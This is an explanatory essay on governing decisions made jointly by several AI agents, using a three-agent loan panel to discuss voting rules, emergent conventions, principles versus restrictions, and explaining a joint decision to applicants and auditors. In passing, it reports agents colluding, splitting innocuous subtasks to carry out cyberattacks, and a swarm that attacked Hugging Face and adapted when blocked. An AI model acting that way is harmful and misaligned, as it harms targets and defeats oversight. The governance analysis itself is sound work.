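# Principles for governing decisions made by several AI agents: transparency, traceability, accountability and human primacy

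## How several AI agents reach one decision

A multi-agent system consists of two or more AI agents whose actions depend on one another. Programmers use such systems to write software, and large companies use them to route work between departments. Several agents, often built and run by different companies, can produce one result together. Rules written for one system and one operator may not settle who must explain that result, reconstruct how it was reached, or answer for it. One proposal is to govern these systems by four principles (transparency, traceability, accountability and human primacy) instead of restricting in advance what the agents may do.

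An agent is an AI system that plans, acts through tools and reacts to the results over several steps. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent's three components in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department that does not commit the government to any policy. A large language model does the planning. A harness, which is ordinary software, turns the model's output into actions and feeds the outcomes back as new input. A scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. Unlike a chatbot that returns one answer, an agent repeatedly plans, acts and observes the results, so it can change course when a step fails. Words such as "plan" and "negotiate" describe output that would count as planning or negotiating if a person produced it, without implying that the agent has understanding or intent.

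Every agent acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. The company that builds an AI system is its provider, and the company that puts it to use is its deployer. A principal need not deal with every agent directly. *Multi-Agent AI is Outpacing the Liability Frameworks Built for Single-Agent Systems* (Srinivasan, 2026) describes an arrangement in which one agent receives a user's request, breaks it into subtasks and passes them to specialised agents, often from other companies. The first agent is an orchestrator, which is an agent or program that divides a task, hands out the parts and combines the results.

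When an agent delegates a task, it also passes on the authority to act. If the orchestrator hands work to a second company's agent, which calls on a third company's agent, the sequence from the principal to the last agent is a delegation chain. Srinivasan points out that the orchestrator may pick the specialists while the task is running, so that no person chose that combination of agents. Chains can also branch. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* quotes Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who describes one person's task spreading across thousands of subagents, after which nobody can easily reconstruct what happened.

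### Three governance settings

How much a company can do about this depends on who governs the other agents. Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by the minimum set of rules that any two agents must both follow when they interact.

Under singular governance, one organisation sets every agent's objectives and permissions and can test or stop the whole system. It may still lose track of what the agents are doing and not know why the system acted as it did. Agents may act faster than reviewers can read, and the information that would explain an outcome is scattered across the agents' separate contexts.

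Federated governance covers several organisations whose agents interact in a shared environment under agreed rules, which the participants negotiate or a platform sets. An organisation cannot look inside another participant's agent, and it cannot test the combined system without the others. Once it has made a commitment to another participant or shared data with it, it cannot withdraw either without that participant's cooperation.

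In open environments, no common authority can issue identities to everyone or order a shutdown. A company may not know whose agent it is dealing with, or whether the other party is an agent at all. Reid and colleagues advise deployers to assume that any counterparty may be hostile. A deployer can limit its own agent to a very narrow task, or rely on voluntary standards whose infrastructure is still immature.

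A company can move from one setting to another without deciding to. For example, a customer-service system built for human customers leaves singular governance when a customer sends their own agent to the chat. For now, the simpler arrangements are more common. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found that organisations rarely connected agents to one another by design, with coding tools the main exception. Many of the systems they saw had only one agent active at a time.

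### Delegation, voting, debate and negotiation

A joint decision is an outcome that several agents produce together and none settled alone. Delegation is the simplest way to reach one. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes an accurate but incomplete summary to a booking agent, which never receives the original message. Because the summary doesn't specify an airport or cabin class, the booking agent relies on assumptions that are usually correct, that the traveller is an executive and is leaving from head office. It buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. A form with compulsory fields would have stopped the booking until the contractor supplied the missing details.

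When agents work in a chain, early mistakes are hard to undo. Reid and colleagues cite Barrak's study of a pipeline with a planner, an executor and a critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors that reached them.

A company can instead put the same question to several agents and combine their answers into one decision using an aggregation rule. The usual rule is majority voting, and the classic argument for it is Condorcet's jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than not, and the voters err independently, a majority is more reliable than a single voter and approaches certainty as the panel grows. In *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), an interview with the philosopher Christian List, List gives a lesser-known example. The political scientist Nicholas Miller used a class's multiple-choice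 exams to construct an imaginary student who always gave the most common answer. That student did much better, on average, than the real ones.

*A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Fujie, 2026) shows that larger panels are also more likely to split. If eleven independent advisers are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right about 92% of the time, but the panel is split about 98% of the time. If *a* is each adviser's accuracy and *n* their number, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as (2√(a(1−a)))ⁿ and the chance of unanimity as aⁿ. The two rates are equal at *a* = 4/5. Below that accuracy, a large enough panel is more likely to split than to be right, so a split vote is not in itself evidence that the decision was wrong.

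The main weakness of voting among language models is that their errors are often not independent. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. A panel of ten agents that share one underlying model may therefore provide far fewer than ten independent votes.

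In a debate, the agents see one another's answers and revise their own before a final vote. This can bring out a fact that only one of them had. It can also produce false consensus, because developers train language models to be agreeable, which in a group leads them to defer to the majority's answer. Designers can instruct one agent to dissent, or prompt each agent to reconsider its position. Even then, the agents' answers lose some of the independence that makes voting useful.

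In negotiation, unlike in the other methods, the agents serve principals with different interests, and the joint decision is a bargain. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes a week-long marketplace that the AI company Anthropic ran in December 2025, where its Claude agents traded items for 69 employees without human intervention. Some runs randomly assigned each person a stronger or a weaker model. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent did not notice their disadvantage and rated their deals about as fair as people with the stronger agent did.

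### A loan with two conditions

Suppose a bank grants a loan only if the applicant's income is sufficient (p) and the collateral, the property that secures the loan, is genuine (q). The bank's orchestrator sends the application to three agents, A, B and C. A different company built each agent and runs it under a contract with the bank, so the setting is federated. Each agent answers yes or no on each condition.

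| | Income suffices (p) | Collateral is genuine (q) | Grant the loan (p and q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent B | yes | no | no |
| Agent C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

If the orchestrator counts votes on the conclusion, the bank refuses the loan by two to one. If it counts votes on each condition and then applies the bank's lending rule, both conditions pass by two to one and the bank grants the loan. The agents' outputs are identical in both cases, so the aggregation rule alone determines whether the applicant gets the money. The aggregation rule also affects each agent's share in causing the result, and an engineer may have set it months earlier as a technical default.

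Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The majority contradicts itself by accepting p, accepting q and rejecting "p and q", although each agent's own answers are consistent. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved in 2002 that no aggregation rule can always avoid such results if it accepts every possible combination of consistent answers, gives all voters equal weight, treats all propositions alike and one at a time, and returns a yes or no on each. A rule that always avoids them must therefore give up one of those properties. The vote on conditions doesn't treat all propositions alike, because it takes votes on p and q and derives the conclusion from them.

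Which rule is better depends on which mistakes the bank most wants to avoid, and that is a question of lending policy. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly four times in five, with all errors independent. When both conditions hold, the vote on conditions grants the loan about 80% of the time and the vote on the conclusion about 70%. When the income suffices but the collateral is a forgery, the vote on conditions wrongly grants the loan in about 9% of cases and the vote on the conclusion in about 7%. The vote on conditions also lets the bank explain a refusal by naming the condition that failed. Under the other rule, the bank here refuses an applicant whom a majority of the panel found to satisfy each condition.

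### Group agency

List and Pettit think the dilemma helps explain how an organised group can be more than the sum of its members. A group that has to stand by its earlier judgments and give coherent reasons must sometimes adopt a conclusion that most of its members reject, as the bank's panel does when it approves the loan although B and C both oppose it. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), they argue that some groups organised in this way, such as firms, courts and states, are agents in their own right.

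List (2021), in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, writes that any agent must have states that represent how things are, states that encode its goals, and the capacity to act on its surroundings in pursuit of those goals. He argues that some groups really meet these conditions, based on how their behaviour is explained. Economists explain what firms do by ascribing goals to them, and scholars of international relations do the same with countries. If an entity's behaviour cannot be explained without ascribing agency to it, there is provisional reason to think the agency is real. Pedestrians who happen to share a street fail this test, as do workers on strike, who act together but remain separate agents.

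List regards group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence, since a corporation is also a goal-directed agent that is not human. He concludes that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as moral agents, which takes more than pursuing goals, or if some arrangement transfers the liability, or both. He was more guarded in the October 2026 interview with Franklin and Rachman, where he said that corporations give lawmakers a template for AI but did not suggest that all of it applies to AI. A court can punish a corporation by taking its assets, but he left open what would count as a sanction on an AI system.

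One could object that a combination of tools is only a larger tool. List allows that weaker AI systems may be best viewed as "advanced tools", and he notes that Hakli and Mäkelä (2019) argue against the moral responsibility of both robots and collective agents. The objection seems right for the loan panel, even by List's own test, because anyone who knows the three sets of answers and the aggregation rule can predict the result exactly without ascribing a belief or an aim to the panel.

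Large groups that organise themselves, such as the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, are a harder case. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training body, told CBS News, in *What is an "AI swarm," and why is it giving tech experts nightmares?*, that a swarm divides the work, leaves notes for the next agent and changes its approach when it is blocked. An observer may well need to attribute a common goal to the group to explain such behaviour. That would not show that the group can bear responsibility, because List distinguishes intentional agency from moral agency.

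### Conventions that no agent chose

Unlike the loan panel's decision, some outcomes emerge without a deciding step. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) warn that groups of agents could develop dangerous capabilities or goals that nobody can attribute to any one agent. The best-documented experiment on this kind of outcome is much less alarming and involves letters of the alphabet.

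*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) describes experiments in which language-model agents played a naming game. In the basic version, 24 copies of one model form a population. At each step the program pairs two of them at random, and each picks a "name" from a list of ten letters in shuffled order. Both agents gain 100 points if their names match and lose 50 if they don't. The prompt contains a record of the agent's last five interactions but does not mention a population, and nothing in the game rewards agreement beyond the pair. The team tested three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 20 to 40 runs for each.

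Populations of all four models settled on a single shared letter. Three of the models did so by the fifteenth round, while Llama 2, the least advanced, took longer. Populations of up to 200 agents also converged, as did populations choosing from 26 letters.

Some letters won far more often than others, and the researchers traced the reason in a version with only two, Q and M. In 10,000 first choices with an empty memory, Llama 3.1 agents picked M 50.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from chance. Testing each agent alone, before any interaction, would therefore have revealed no preference. The second choice was also balanced, but by the third, the share of M had risen to about 56%. Agents nearly always kept a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure, but they responded differently to the same history when the letters were swapped. An agent that had played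 M and then Q, and failed both times, returned to M in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M returned to Q in only 45%. Agents then met M more often in successful rounds, which reinforced it, and the population shifted towards M.

That result is clearest in the two-letter game, where none of the four models showed a significant bias at the start. With ten letters, individual agents using the two newer Llama models already favoured some letters, so the population partly amplified an existing bias.

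The team also tried to overturn conventions by adding agents that always used the rival letter. The share of these agents needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and on which letter the population had settled on. The 2% figure came from a Llama 3 population of 48, in which a single agent was enough. Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker letter without any such agents. An experiment with human subjects, which the team cites for comparison, supports a threshold of 25%.

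Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have recognised a well-known game from their training data and reproduced its known outcome. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) rejects this as a sufficient explanation. Data leakage may partly explain why populations converge, but it is a weaker explanation for a preference for M that appears only at the third interaction, or for tipping points that differ so much between models. The larger uncertainty is whether any of this applies to commercial systems, since the experiment used identical copies, random pairings, meaningless letters and models that are now old. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) addresses one of these limitations by varying which agents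 can meet.

Baronchelli, one of the experimenters, sees the same pattern in markets. He points to simulations by Calvano and colleagues in which simple pricing algorithms learned to set prices above the competitive level without communicating. He argues that nobody authorises the terms that come to prevail across thousands of bargains, even though a principal authorises each bargain its agent makes. If the agents of many lenders and brokers dealt with one another daily, they could settle on a working standard of "sufficient income" that no bank had adopted.

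### The question behind each principle

Transparency means that the people entitled to know how a joint decision came about, including the loan applicant, can find out and understand it. Traceability means that someone can reconstruct from records what happened and in what order. Accountability means that an identified person or organisation must explain the conduct to someone able to judge it and impose consequences. Human primacy means that people's goals come first when the agents' own or derived goals diverge from them, and that people keep the authority to overrule the result.

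## Regulating by principle and regulating by restriction

The four principles set aims for a joint decision and leave the people who run the agents to work out how to meet them. Lawmakers can also write detailed rules, or forbid certain systems and actions in advance. They choose how precise to make a norm and, separately, whether it should set an aim or forbid something, so principles and bans are not opposite ends of a single scale.

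### Precision and prohibition

The legal scholar and economist Louis Kaplow analysed how precise laws should be in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while a court or regulator decides much of what a standard requires afterwards. In one of his examples, a rule forbids driving faster than 55 miles per hour and a standard forbids driving at an excessive speed. Both are prohibitions and differ only in precision.

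A principle is a broad standard that sets an aim. A detailed rule specifies in advance what someone must do. A restriction forbids, caps or licenses a kind of system or action in advance, and its wording can be precise or vague. For the bank whose three agents vote on an applicant's income and collateral, the possible norms look like this:

| | Sets an aim or duty | Forbids or caps |
|---|---|---|
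| Broad | Principle: the bank must ensure that applicants can understand why it refused them. | Vague restriction: the bank must not give agents excessive authority over loans. |
| Precise | Detailed rule: within 14 days of a refusal, the bank must send the applicant each agent's answers and the aggregation rule. | Precise restriction: agents must not grant a loan above €50,000 without a loan officer's signature. |

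A detailed rule costs more to write than a broad principle because someone has to investigate the question and settle it in advance. A principle costs more to apply because firms need advice on what it means and disputes need a ruling. Kaplow concluded that rules tend to be preferable where the same situation arises often. Suppose a detailed rule costs *D* more to draft than a principle and saves *c* on each decision. The rule becomes cheaper once it has governed more than *D/c* decisions. If *D* is €2 million and *c* is €20, the break-even point is 100,000 loan decisions. Agents that process applications all day could reach this number quickly, so by Kaplow's reasoning detailed rules would suit them better, unless the rules go out of date first.

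The legal scholar Julia Black argued in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles-Based Regulation* (2008) that principles-based regulation needs more than broad wording. Regulators and firms must also share an understanding of what the principles require, which they build through guidance, supervision and enforcement. She described several ways such a regime can defeat itself. Firms that are unsure what a principle requires may act cautiously and copy one another, losing the flexibility the principles were meant to give them. Without enforcement, the principles lack credibility, but if regulators punish firms heavily for reasonable misreadings, the firms will demand detailed rules.

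### Testing the case for principles

The argument for governing agents by principle has four premises: agent systems change faster than rules, harm depends on how people combine the agents, deployers know their systems best, and regulators can judge the results afterwards.

There is good evidence that the technology changes quickly. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), voluntary guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), reached version 1.5 on 20 May 2026. After receiving feedback from more than 60 companies on the first version, IMDA added a discussion of systemic and multi-agent risks. The framework also describes gaps in how companies verify an agent's identity and offers some of its advice only for the interim. A statute that fixed such details would soon be outdated. Other details are more stable. For example, a bank could record who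 chose its aggregation rule, and when, whichever models its agents use. Rapid change is therefore a reason to keep technical specifications out of statutes, but a much weaker reason to avoid precise duties altogether.

The premise about combination also has support. Hammond and colleagues sort multi-agent failures into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, all of which involve more than one agent. *A Wake-Up Call for Governance of Multi-Agent AI Interactions* (Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz, 2025) cites research in which seemingly safe agents could carry out cyberattacks by sharing out innocuous-looking subtasks. Nugteren's policy brief for the Quebec AI institute Mila cites a market crash in which interacting algorithms temporarily erased nearly $1 trillion in value within minutes, although no individual system malfunctioned. Licensing each agent would not have prevented these failures,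 and licensing agents A, B and C would not settle whether the bank should count votes on the conclusion or on each condition.

A restriction can apply to the combined effect of several agents' decisions, so principles don't necessarily work better than restrictions here. After the "flash crash" of May 2010, American regulators introduced circuit breakers for individual shares. These pause trading when a share's price moves too far too fast, and nobody has to decide first which algorithm was at fault.

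The claim that deployers know their systems best is weaker when several companies are involved. The bank knows its lending policy, its customers and what it uses the three agents for, but it did not build any of them. IMDA warns that agents from outside suppliers can be hard to observe and control. Each provider knows its own agent, but possibly nobody knows how the whole system behaves.

Even a well-informed company may not act on what it knows. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI and Governance* records that participants at a 2024 retreat expected companies to gain a competitive advantage by reducing human oversight of their agents. If the participants were right, a principle that relies on the deployer's judgment needs an outside check.

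A regulator can judge results afterwards only if it can find out what happened and whose agents were involved. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, 2025) says new infrastructure should attribute actions to particular agents and their users, shape interactions, and detect and remedy harmful actions. Writers at the newsletter AI Frontiers concluded in 2026 that people still lack the infrastructure to identify, track and control today's agents. The bank can partly fill this gap by putting record-keeping duties in its contracts with the three providers. In an open environment, where a company may not know whose agent it is dealing with, a regulator mostly can't get the information it needs yet.

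Judging decisions afterwards also assumes that someone can repair the damage. The bank can reconsider a refused application, but it cannot make a leaked tax return confidential again. IMDA considers reversibility when assessing how severe a risk is, and observes that a contract or sale can be hard to reverse because it creates further obligations. When nobody can undo a harm, a later penalty can only deter others or pay for compensation, and it does neither if the responsible company has disappeared or has no money.

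### Britain's experience before 2008

Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) regulated by principle on a large scale. Its handbook contained eleven Principles for Businesses, one of which required firms to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. In 2007 the FSA set out plans to rely more on such principles and less on detailed rules. It could fine a firm for breaching a principle.

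In September of that year, savers queued outside the branches of Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that depended heavily on short-term borrowing from financial markets. The FSA's internal audit, published in March 2008, found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's management hard enough about the weaknesses in its business model. A year later Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said that a principles-based approach does not work with people who have no principles. The FSA moved to more intensive supervision.

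This episode is weak evidence against broad wording, though it is often cited as a case against principles. Northern Rock had met the detailed capital rules in force at the time, and the financial crisis also hit the United States, where regulators relied more on detailed rules. The episode better supports the conclusion that regulating by principle requires supervisors with the staff and confidence to challenge a firm's account of itself.

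A later dispute showed that binding principles can have real force. British banks had sold payment protection insurance to many borrowers who did not need it or could not claim on it. The banks argued that the FSA could not use its general principles to require compensation from firms that had complied with the specific sales rules. The High Court in London rejected this argument in 2011, and the industry went on to pay customers more than £30 billion, years late. The principles protected customers where the specific rules had a gap, but the banks had a fair complaint that they learned what the principles required only after they had sold the policies.

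Voluntary principles lack even this remedy. The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that AI companies had borrowed the form of medical ethics without the institutions behind it. AI development lacked medicine's shared aim of patient welfare, its long professional history, its tested ways of turning principles into practice, and its disciplinary bodies. His argument applies most strongly to voluntary codes and guidance, and less to a regime like the FSA's. Reid and colleagues, whose multi-agent guidance is also voluntary, exclude cases in which a human principal breaks agreed rules, which are the cases for which a regulator needs enforcement powers.

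### The case for limits

Some researchers would restrict agents in advance. In the Hugging Face paper *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank agents on a five-level scale by how much control people give up. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between set paths. At the third, it picks tools and their inputs, and at the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the highest level, the model writes and runs new code, and the researchers think developers should not build such systems.

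They compare benefits and risks for fourteen values, including accuracy, privacy and safety. Some benefits grow with autonomy, since a more autonomous agent needs less guidance and can save more time, but the risks to privacy, security and safety grow too. At the first four levels of autonomy, developers control which code an agent can use and can, for example, block communication with third parties. An agent that writes and runs its own code can create security breaches its developers did not foresee. The researchers found many foreseeable harms from full autonomy and no clear benefit.

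They also cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared the warning systems and discovered the error. The example supports having a person check a warning before any irreversible response, whether or not the computer wrote its own code.

Supporters of full autonomy reply that it could compensate for human error, or that general AI, which they expect to be fully autonomous, could help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control even over a general AI. Their evidence, drawn from research literature, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, suggests that risk rises with autonomy but does not measure by how much.

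The proposed ban's scope is also hard to determine. The paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and execute code "beyond predefined constraints", but its table gives the example of a program that writes code at a user's request and runs it. That example is broad enough to include ordinary coding assistants. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that IMDA describes, can write, test and deploy code, but by default it asks for approval before editing files or running commands. A ban based on the narrower definition would probably allow it, but someone would have to decide which constraints are strict enough, so the ban would need as much interpretation as a principle.

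A scale for single agents is also of little use for assessing joint decisions. The loan agents only answer yes or no, which puts them near the bottom of the scale, but together they determine whether someone gets a loan.

Companies often use limits to carry out a principle. IMDA recommends giving an agent only the tools and data it needs, and using software to block forbidden tools instead of instructing the agent not to use them. Dayos, an automation company in one of IMDA's case studies, sorted its IT requests by how severe a mistake would be, whether staff could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent handles about 60% of requests without an engineer. Another 30% need an engineer's approval, and the agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. At Bank of Singapore, agents draft memos on the sources of clients' wealth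 but have no authority to make credit decisions.

Limits are most justified where a mistake would be severe and irreversible. Unlike a later penalty, a technical limit on payments or data access can stop an agent even if nobody can find its owner. However, it also blocks harmless actions. If a bank required a signature on every loan, it would catch some bad decisions but delay many good ones.

### Moving from principles to rules

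Regulators can change their mix of principles and rules over time. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recommends that policymakers begin by requiring developers of the most advanced AI models to follow high-level principles. Regulators and third parties would closely oversee how developers comply, and governments would urgently build regulators' expertise. The requirements would become more specific as knowledge grows. The right level of detail can vary by requirement, and some could be rules from the start.

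The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- People understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are best placed to improve those practices.
- Developers' incentives do not match the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can assess a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules.
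- Developers can cope with regulatory uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that anyone who disputes these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules. Several of the assumptions also seem to hold for multi-agent systems, particularly those about immature practices and poorly understood risks, but the last one fits such systems poorly. A leading AI developer can afford lawyers to interpret a vague duty, while a small lender that buys agents from three suppliers may not be able to. For that lender, a short list of required records could be cheaper and safer than a broad duty to be transparent.

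The bank's duty to explain refusals could follow this path. A regulator might first require only that applicants can understand the reasons, then compare what different banks send out and prescribe the format that works best. A cap on loans that agents grant without a signature could apply from the first day. The sequence depends on the regulator collecting evidence and acting on it. Otherwise, the principles may stay vague indefinitely.

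### The workshop memo

*Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* is the most direct attempt to set principles for multi-agent systems. The memo came from a 2026 workshop in Paris held by the Cooperative AI Foundation and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The workshop brought together 40 experts, according to *When AI Agents Meet* (2026), the foundation's notice for a follow-up seminar. The foundation's announcement *New Memo*, dated 2 September 2026, lists five areas for action.

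*Identify* means giving agents standardised IDs and keeping registries of models, so people can attribute an action to an agent and hold someone accountable for it. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz compare this with shipping, where tracking systems show a vessel's position, ownership and past routes. In the loan case, an ID would show which provider's agent judged the collateral genuine.

*Evaluate* covers tests of how agents behave with other systems, including whether they collude, conflict or give way to hostile influence. For the bank, that means testing A, B and C together.

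*Monitor* calls for continuous observation and automated containment that can respond as fast as the agents act. Automated containment is a restriction because it stops an action without waiting for anyone to judge it. The memo therefore combines principles with restrictions.

*Report* would create ways to identify and report incidents before they grow into wider failures. If several banks noticed that the same agent was accepting forged documents, a shared reporting system could reveal the pattern sooner than separate complaints. Such a system would also supply some of the evidence needed by the regulators Schuett and colleagues describe.

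*Incentivise* refers to liability, insurance and procurement standards. A bank could refuse to buy an agent that keeps no records, and an insurer could charge more to cover one.

A threshold is a value at which additional duties begin. The foundation's announcement does not give any, despite the memo's title. The best-known thresholds in AI law concern the computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, used 10²⁶. Schuett and colleagues describe computation as a stand-in for a model's capabilities, which are a stand-in for risk, so the threshold serves only as a first filter.

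The amount of training is an even rougher guide to the risk of multi-agent systems. A thousand copies of one model need no more training than a single copy, but they may behave very differently as a group. A useful threshold would have to measure the combined system, for example by the number of interacting agents, the money they can move, or the share of their decisions that no person reviews. Each of these measures would miss some dangerous systems and catch some harmless ones. Companies could also avoid a limit on the number of agents by splitting one system into several.

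### Which official texts contain the four principles

The EU AI Act uses every kind of norm in the table of loan examples. It bans some practices, including certain forms of social scoring, with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. For high-risk systems it sets broad requirements, and European standards bodies write the technical detail. Systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals are high-risk, so the loan panel would probably fall under these requirements. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed the requirements for such systems to December 2027. The Act has no special regime for multi-agent systems. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz credit the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI as the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of multi-agent interactions.

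The AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, date from 2019 and apply to AI in general. In the OECD's *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence*, the accountability principle includes a duty to make datasets, processes and decisions traceable.

| Text | Transparency | Traceability | Accountability | Human primacy | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
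| IMDA framework, version 1.5 (May 2026) | Tell users what agents may do and how they use data | Unique agent identities; logs of actions and interactions | "Make humans meaningfully accountable" | "Meaningful human oversight", with approval at significant checkpoints | None: voluntary guidance |
| Workshop memo, as summarised by the Cooperative AI Foundation (September 2026) | Not named | Agent IDs and registries for "attribution" | "Accountability", supported by liability and insurance | "Oversight", without saying who comes first | None: recommendations |
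| EU AI Act (2024, amended 2026) | Deployers can interpret the output and use it properly | Automatic event logs | An "accountability framework" inside the provider | "Human oversight"; promoting "human-centric" AI is a stated purpose | Binding, with fines; high-risk duties for credit scoring from December 2027 |
| OECD AI Principles (2019, updated 2024) | "Transparency and explainability" | "Traceability" of datasets, processes and decisions | AI actors answer for systems according to their roles | "Human agency and oversight"; people can override or decommission systems | None: a political commitment by governments |

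Other texts on agents cover some of the same topics. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), an international research agenda, has a companion report with ten principles for managing the risks of agents. They include legibility, traceable identity, auditability and human oversight, but none is called accountability. Another of the ten, least privilege, is a restriction presented as a principle, since it gives an agent no more access than it needs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also cites a research report from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. The report, which creates no legal duties, lists threats specific to multi-agent systems: false outputs that spread from agent to agent, conflicts that end in deadlock, and overloaded resources.

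The IMDA framework, the AI Act and the OECD principles each contain all four ideas if related provisions count, but none sets out the four together as principles for joint decisions. Human primacy is the least fully covered. The texts give people ways to supervise, override or stop a system, and the AI Act and the OECD principles also describe AI as "human-centric". However, none states plainly that human goals prevail when an agent's derived goals conflict with them.

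The IMDA framework comes closest because it covers all four subjects and deals directly with interactions between agents, but it is voluntary. The AI Act is binding on the bank, but its requirements were written for a single system. A regulator applying it to the loan panel would first have to decide whether A, B, C and the orchestrator are one high-risk system or several.

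## Making a joint decision transparent

An applicant may ask the bank how it reached its decision, whether the law treats the loan panel as one system or several. The bank could reply with a one-line notice, a letter explaining its reasons or thousands of lines of computer records, and call any of these transparent. Which is adequate depends on who is asking, what they want to do with the answer and when they need it.

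In *Re-Framing Transparency, Interpretability, and Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Woodgate, Collins and colleagues define something as transparent to an observer to the degree that the observer can obtain the relevant information about it. The same loan decision can therefore be transparent to the bank's engineers and opaque to the applicant. Woodgate and colleagues also point out that people cannot always use the information available to them. This is why the principle of transparency requires understanding as well as access.

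### Disclosure, interpretability and explanation

Companies sometimes use "transparency" to mean only that they disclose their use of AI. A notice such as "we use AI to assess applications" is useful to loan applicants, but it is the same whether the bank approves or refuses the loan, so it doesn't explain the decision.

Interpretability is how well an observer can understand a system. Woodgate and colleagues describe it in terms of how much the available information reduces the observer's uncertainty or improves their predictions. It depends on the observer's knowledge as well as the system, so a credit analyst may find an agent interpretable when a customer does not. In an explanation, someone gives someone else reasons, and those reasons can be wrong.

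In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone operator in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that people in this position are entitled to an explanation, in a form they can understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough. The court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how different data would have changed the result.

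### What a joint decision adds

An explanation of one model's output covers why agent B rejected the collateral, but not what the orchestrator did with that answer. To explain the joint decision, the bank needs four more pieces of information.

The bank needs to know which agents took part, which may not be obvious if the orchestrator chose them while the task was running. It also needs to know what each agent received and sent back. The booking agent that bought a ticket from the wrong airport could have explained its choice accurately, but the mistake began with the incomplete summary it received. Finally, the bank needs the aggregation rule and a record of dissent, meaning the answers that the final result overrode.

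*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which an orchestrator sends the same prompt to several different models, which work in parallel without seeing one another's answers. The system keeps every answer, including those that lose, so reviewers can see where the models disagreed. If the agents debate before voting, the bank should also keep their first answers, because the final count doesn't show which agents gave way to the majority. Agreement is harder to interpret than dissent because models often make the same mistakes.

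Suppose each of the three providers sends the bank an accurate explanation of its agent's answers. Agent A found the income sufficient and the collateral genuine. Agent B accepted the income but rejected the collateral because the registry number on the deed did not match. Agent C accepted the collateral but left out overtime pay and found the income too low. The bank granted the loan even though two of the three explanations support refusing it.

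The three explanations are true, but they omit that the orchestrator took a vote on each condition and then applied the bank's lending rule. Someone who has read all three, and thinks the bank equally likely to count votes on the conditions or on the conclusion, has only a 50% chance of predicting the outcome correctly. If they also knew which votes the bank counts, they could predict it with certainty.

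### Three explanations of one loan

The applicant needs an explanation when the bank makes its decision, in order to check the facts and decide whether to accept the loan:

> We have approved your loan. Three automated checks examined your income and your property documents. Two of the three found your income sufficient, and two of the three found the documents genuine. We require a majority on each point. One check found your income too low without your overtime pay, so you may want to consider whether you could afford the repayments if your overtime stopped.

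An auditor may arrive months later and want to know whether the bank followed its own rule, and whether the rule is a sensible one:

> Agents A, B and C received the same file. A marked both the income and collateral conditions as met, B marked only income, and C marked only collateral. The orchestrator took a majority vote on each condition and approved the loan because both passed. The head of lending adopted this rule on 3 March. A majority vote on the loan itself would have led to a refusal, because B and C each found one condition unmet. No employee reviewed the case.

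The bank's loan officer needs to act before the money leaves the bank:

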